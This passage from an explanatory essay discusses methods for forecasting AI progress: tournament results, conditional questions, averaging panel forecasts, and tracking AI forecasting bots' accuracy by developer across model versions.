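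Forecasts in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament did poorly despite the prize money. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered an earlier series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020. Their numeric forecasts had an average log score of 1.77, compared with 0.70 in the tournament (higher is better). Choosing participants carefully may therefore matter more than offering prizes, though only 11 numeric questions from the earlier series had resolved, and they may have been easier.

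Another proposal is to use conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely AI companies are to delay a release if a government passes a certain law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends them because a decision-maker cannot learn from a plain probability whether her own actions would change it. Bosse and colleagues call them perhaps the most promising next step for automated question writing.

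Conditional questions are useful for decisions but inefficient for identifying good forecasters. A conditional question is scored only if its condition comes true, so 100 questions whose conditions each have a 20% chance will produce about 20 scores. Organisers can avoid this loss by also asking for the probability if the condition does not come true, because one of the two forecasts will then always be scored. But nobody observes both outcomes, so a forecaster can be right about what happened after a law passed and wrong about what would have happened without it, which is the part the decision-maker needs.

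### Averaging instead of choosing

Averaging a panel's forecasts requires no past scores at all. For any question, with outcome X and forecasts p₁ to pₙ whose mean is p̄,

average of (pᵢ − X)² = (p̄ − X)² + variance of the forecasts.

The mean forecast therefore always scores better than the average panelist, by exactly the variance of the forecasts. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the gain is 0.01, twice what the invented panel gained by picking its top tenth based on ten related AI questions. The organiser gets this gain without waiting for any questions to resolve.

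Averaging forecasts may help most at long horizons, where individuals are least reliable. In the data of Tetlock and colleagues, it improved accuracy most for the 25-year forecasts. A more complicated method that tries to account for forecasters having different information did better than a simple average at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly ahead at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that most of the disagreement at 25 years is random error, which averaging removes.

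A panel of forecasters does not need to be very large. The AI questions that Prieto analysed had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, and the number of forecasters was unrelated to accuracy.

Averaging cannot correct a shared error, so if a panel expects slower AI progress than occurs, its average forecast of progress will be too low. Proxy scores have the same weakness. A ranking by past accuracy might identify the few panelists who were right, so there is still a case for choosing forecasters when the panel leans one way.

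The organiser can also average the forecasts of the top tenth of panelists. This works best if they still disagree with one another. If she chose them by their scores on ten related questions about AI progress, many will lean the same way, and averaging will help less. When few AI questions have resolved, it is safer to average everyone's forecasts and give somewhat more weight to people with good records.

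### Scoring developers instead of models

Because AI systems are replaced quickly, it makes sense to keep a score for each developer's whole system and carry it over from one version to the next. The value of that score depends on how well a developer's past success predicts its next version's, which plays the same role as t did for people. If the true skill of old and new versions has a correlation of 0.5 across developers, the old version's record on 300 questions is still a much better guide to the new version's skill than the new version's answers to ten related questions.

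The relationship seems fairly strong for the few developers whose bots repeatedly place in the top ten of Metaculus's tournaments. A long-running record should compare developers with one another within each season, not track their raw scores over time, because almost every new version of a bot is better than the last and old scores will understate every developer's current ability.

A developer can also test a new model on questions asked before the model existed. Bosse and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out near the end of 2025, make forecasts from saved evidence that GPT-5 had collected in October. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, and GPT-5 scored 0.149 with the same evidence.

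Giving models the same saved evidence shows which one uses it better, but not which is better at finding evidence. Saved evidence also goes out of date as newer models learn the outcomes in training, so a developer who wants a continuous record has to collect new questions and evidence every few months. The developer also has to run the old and new versions side by side on at least one set before retiring the old version.
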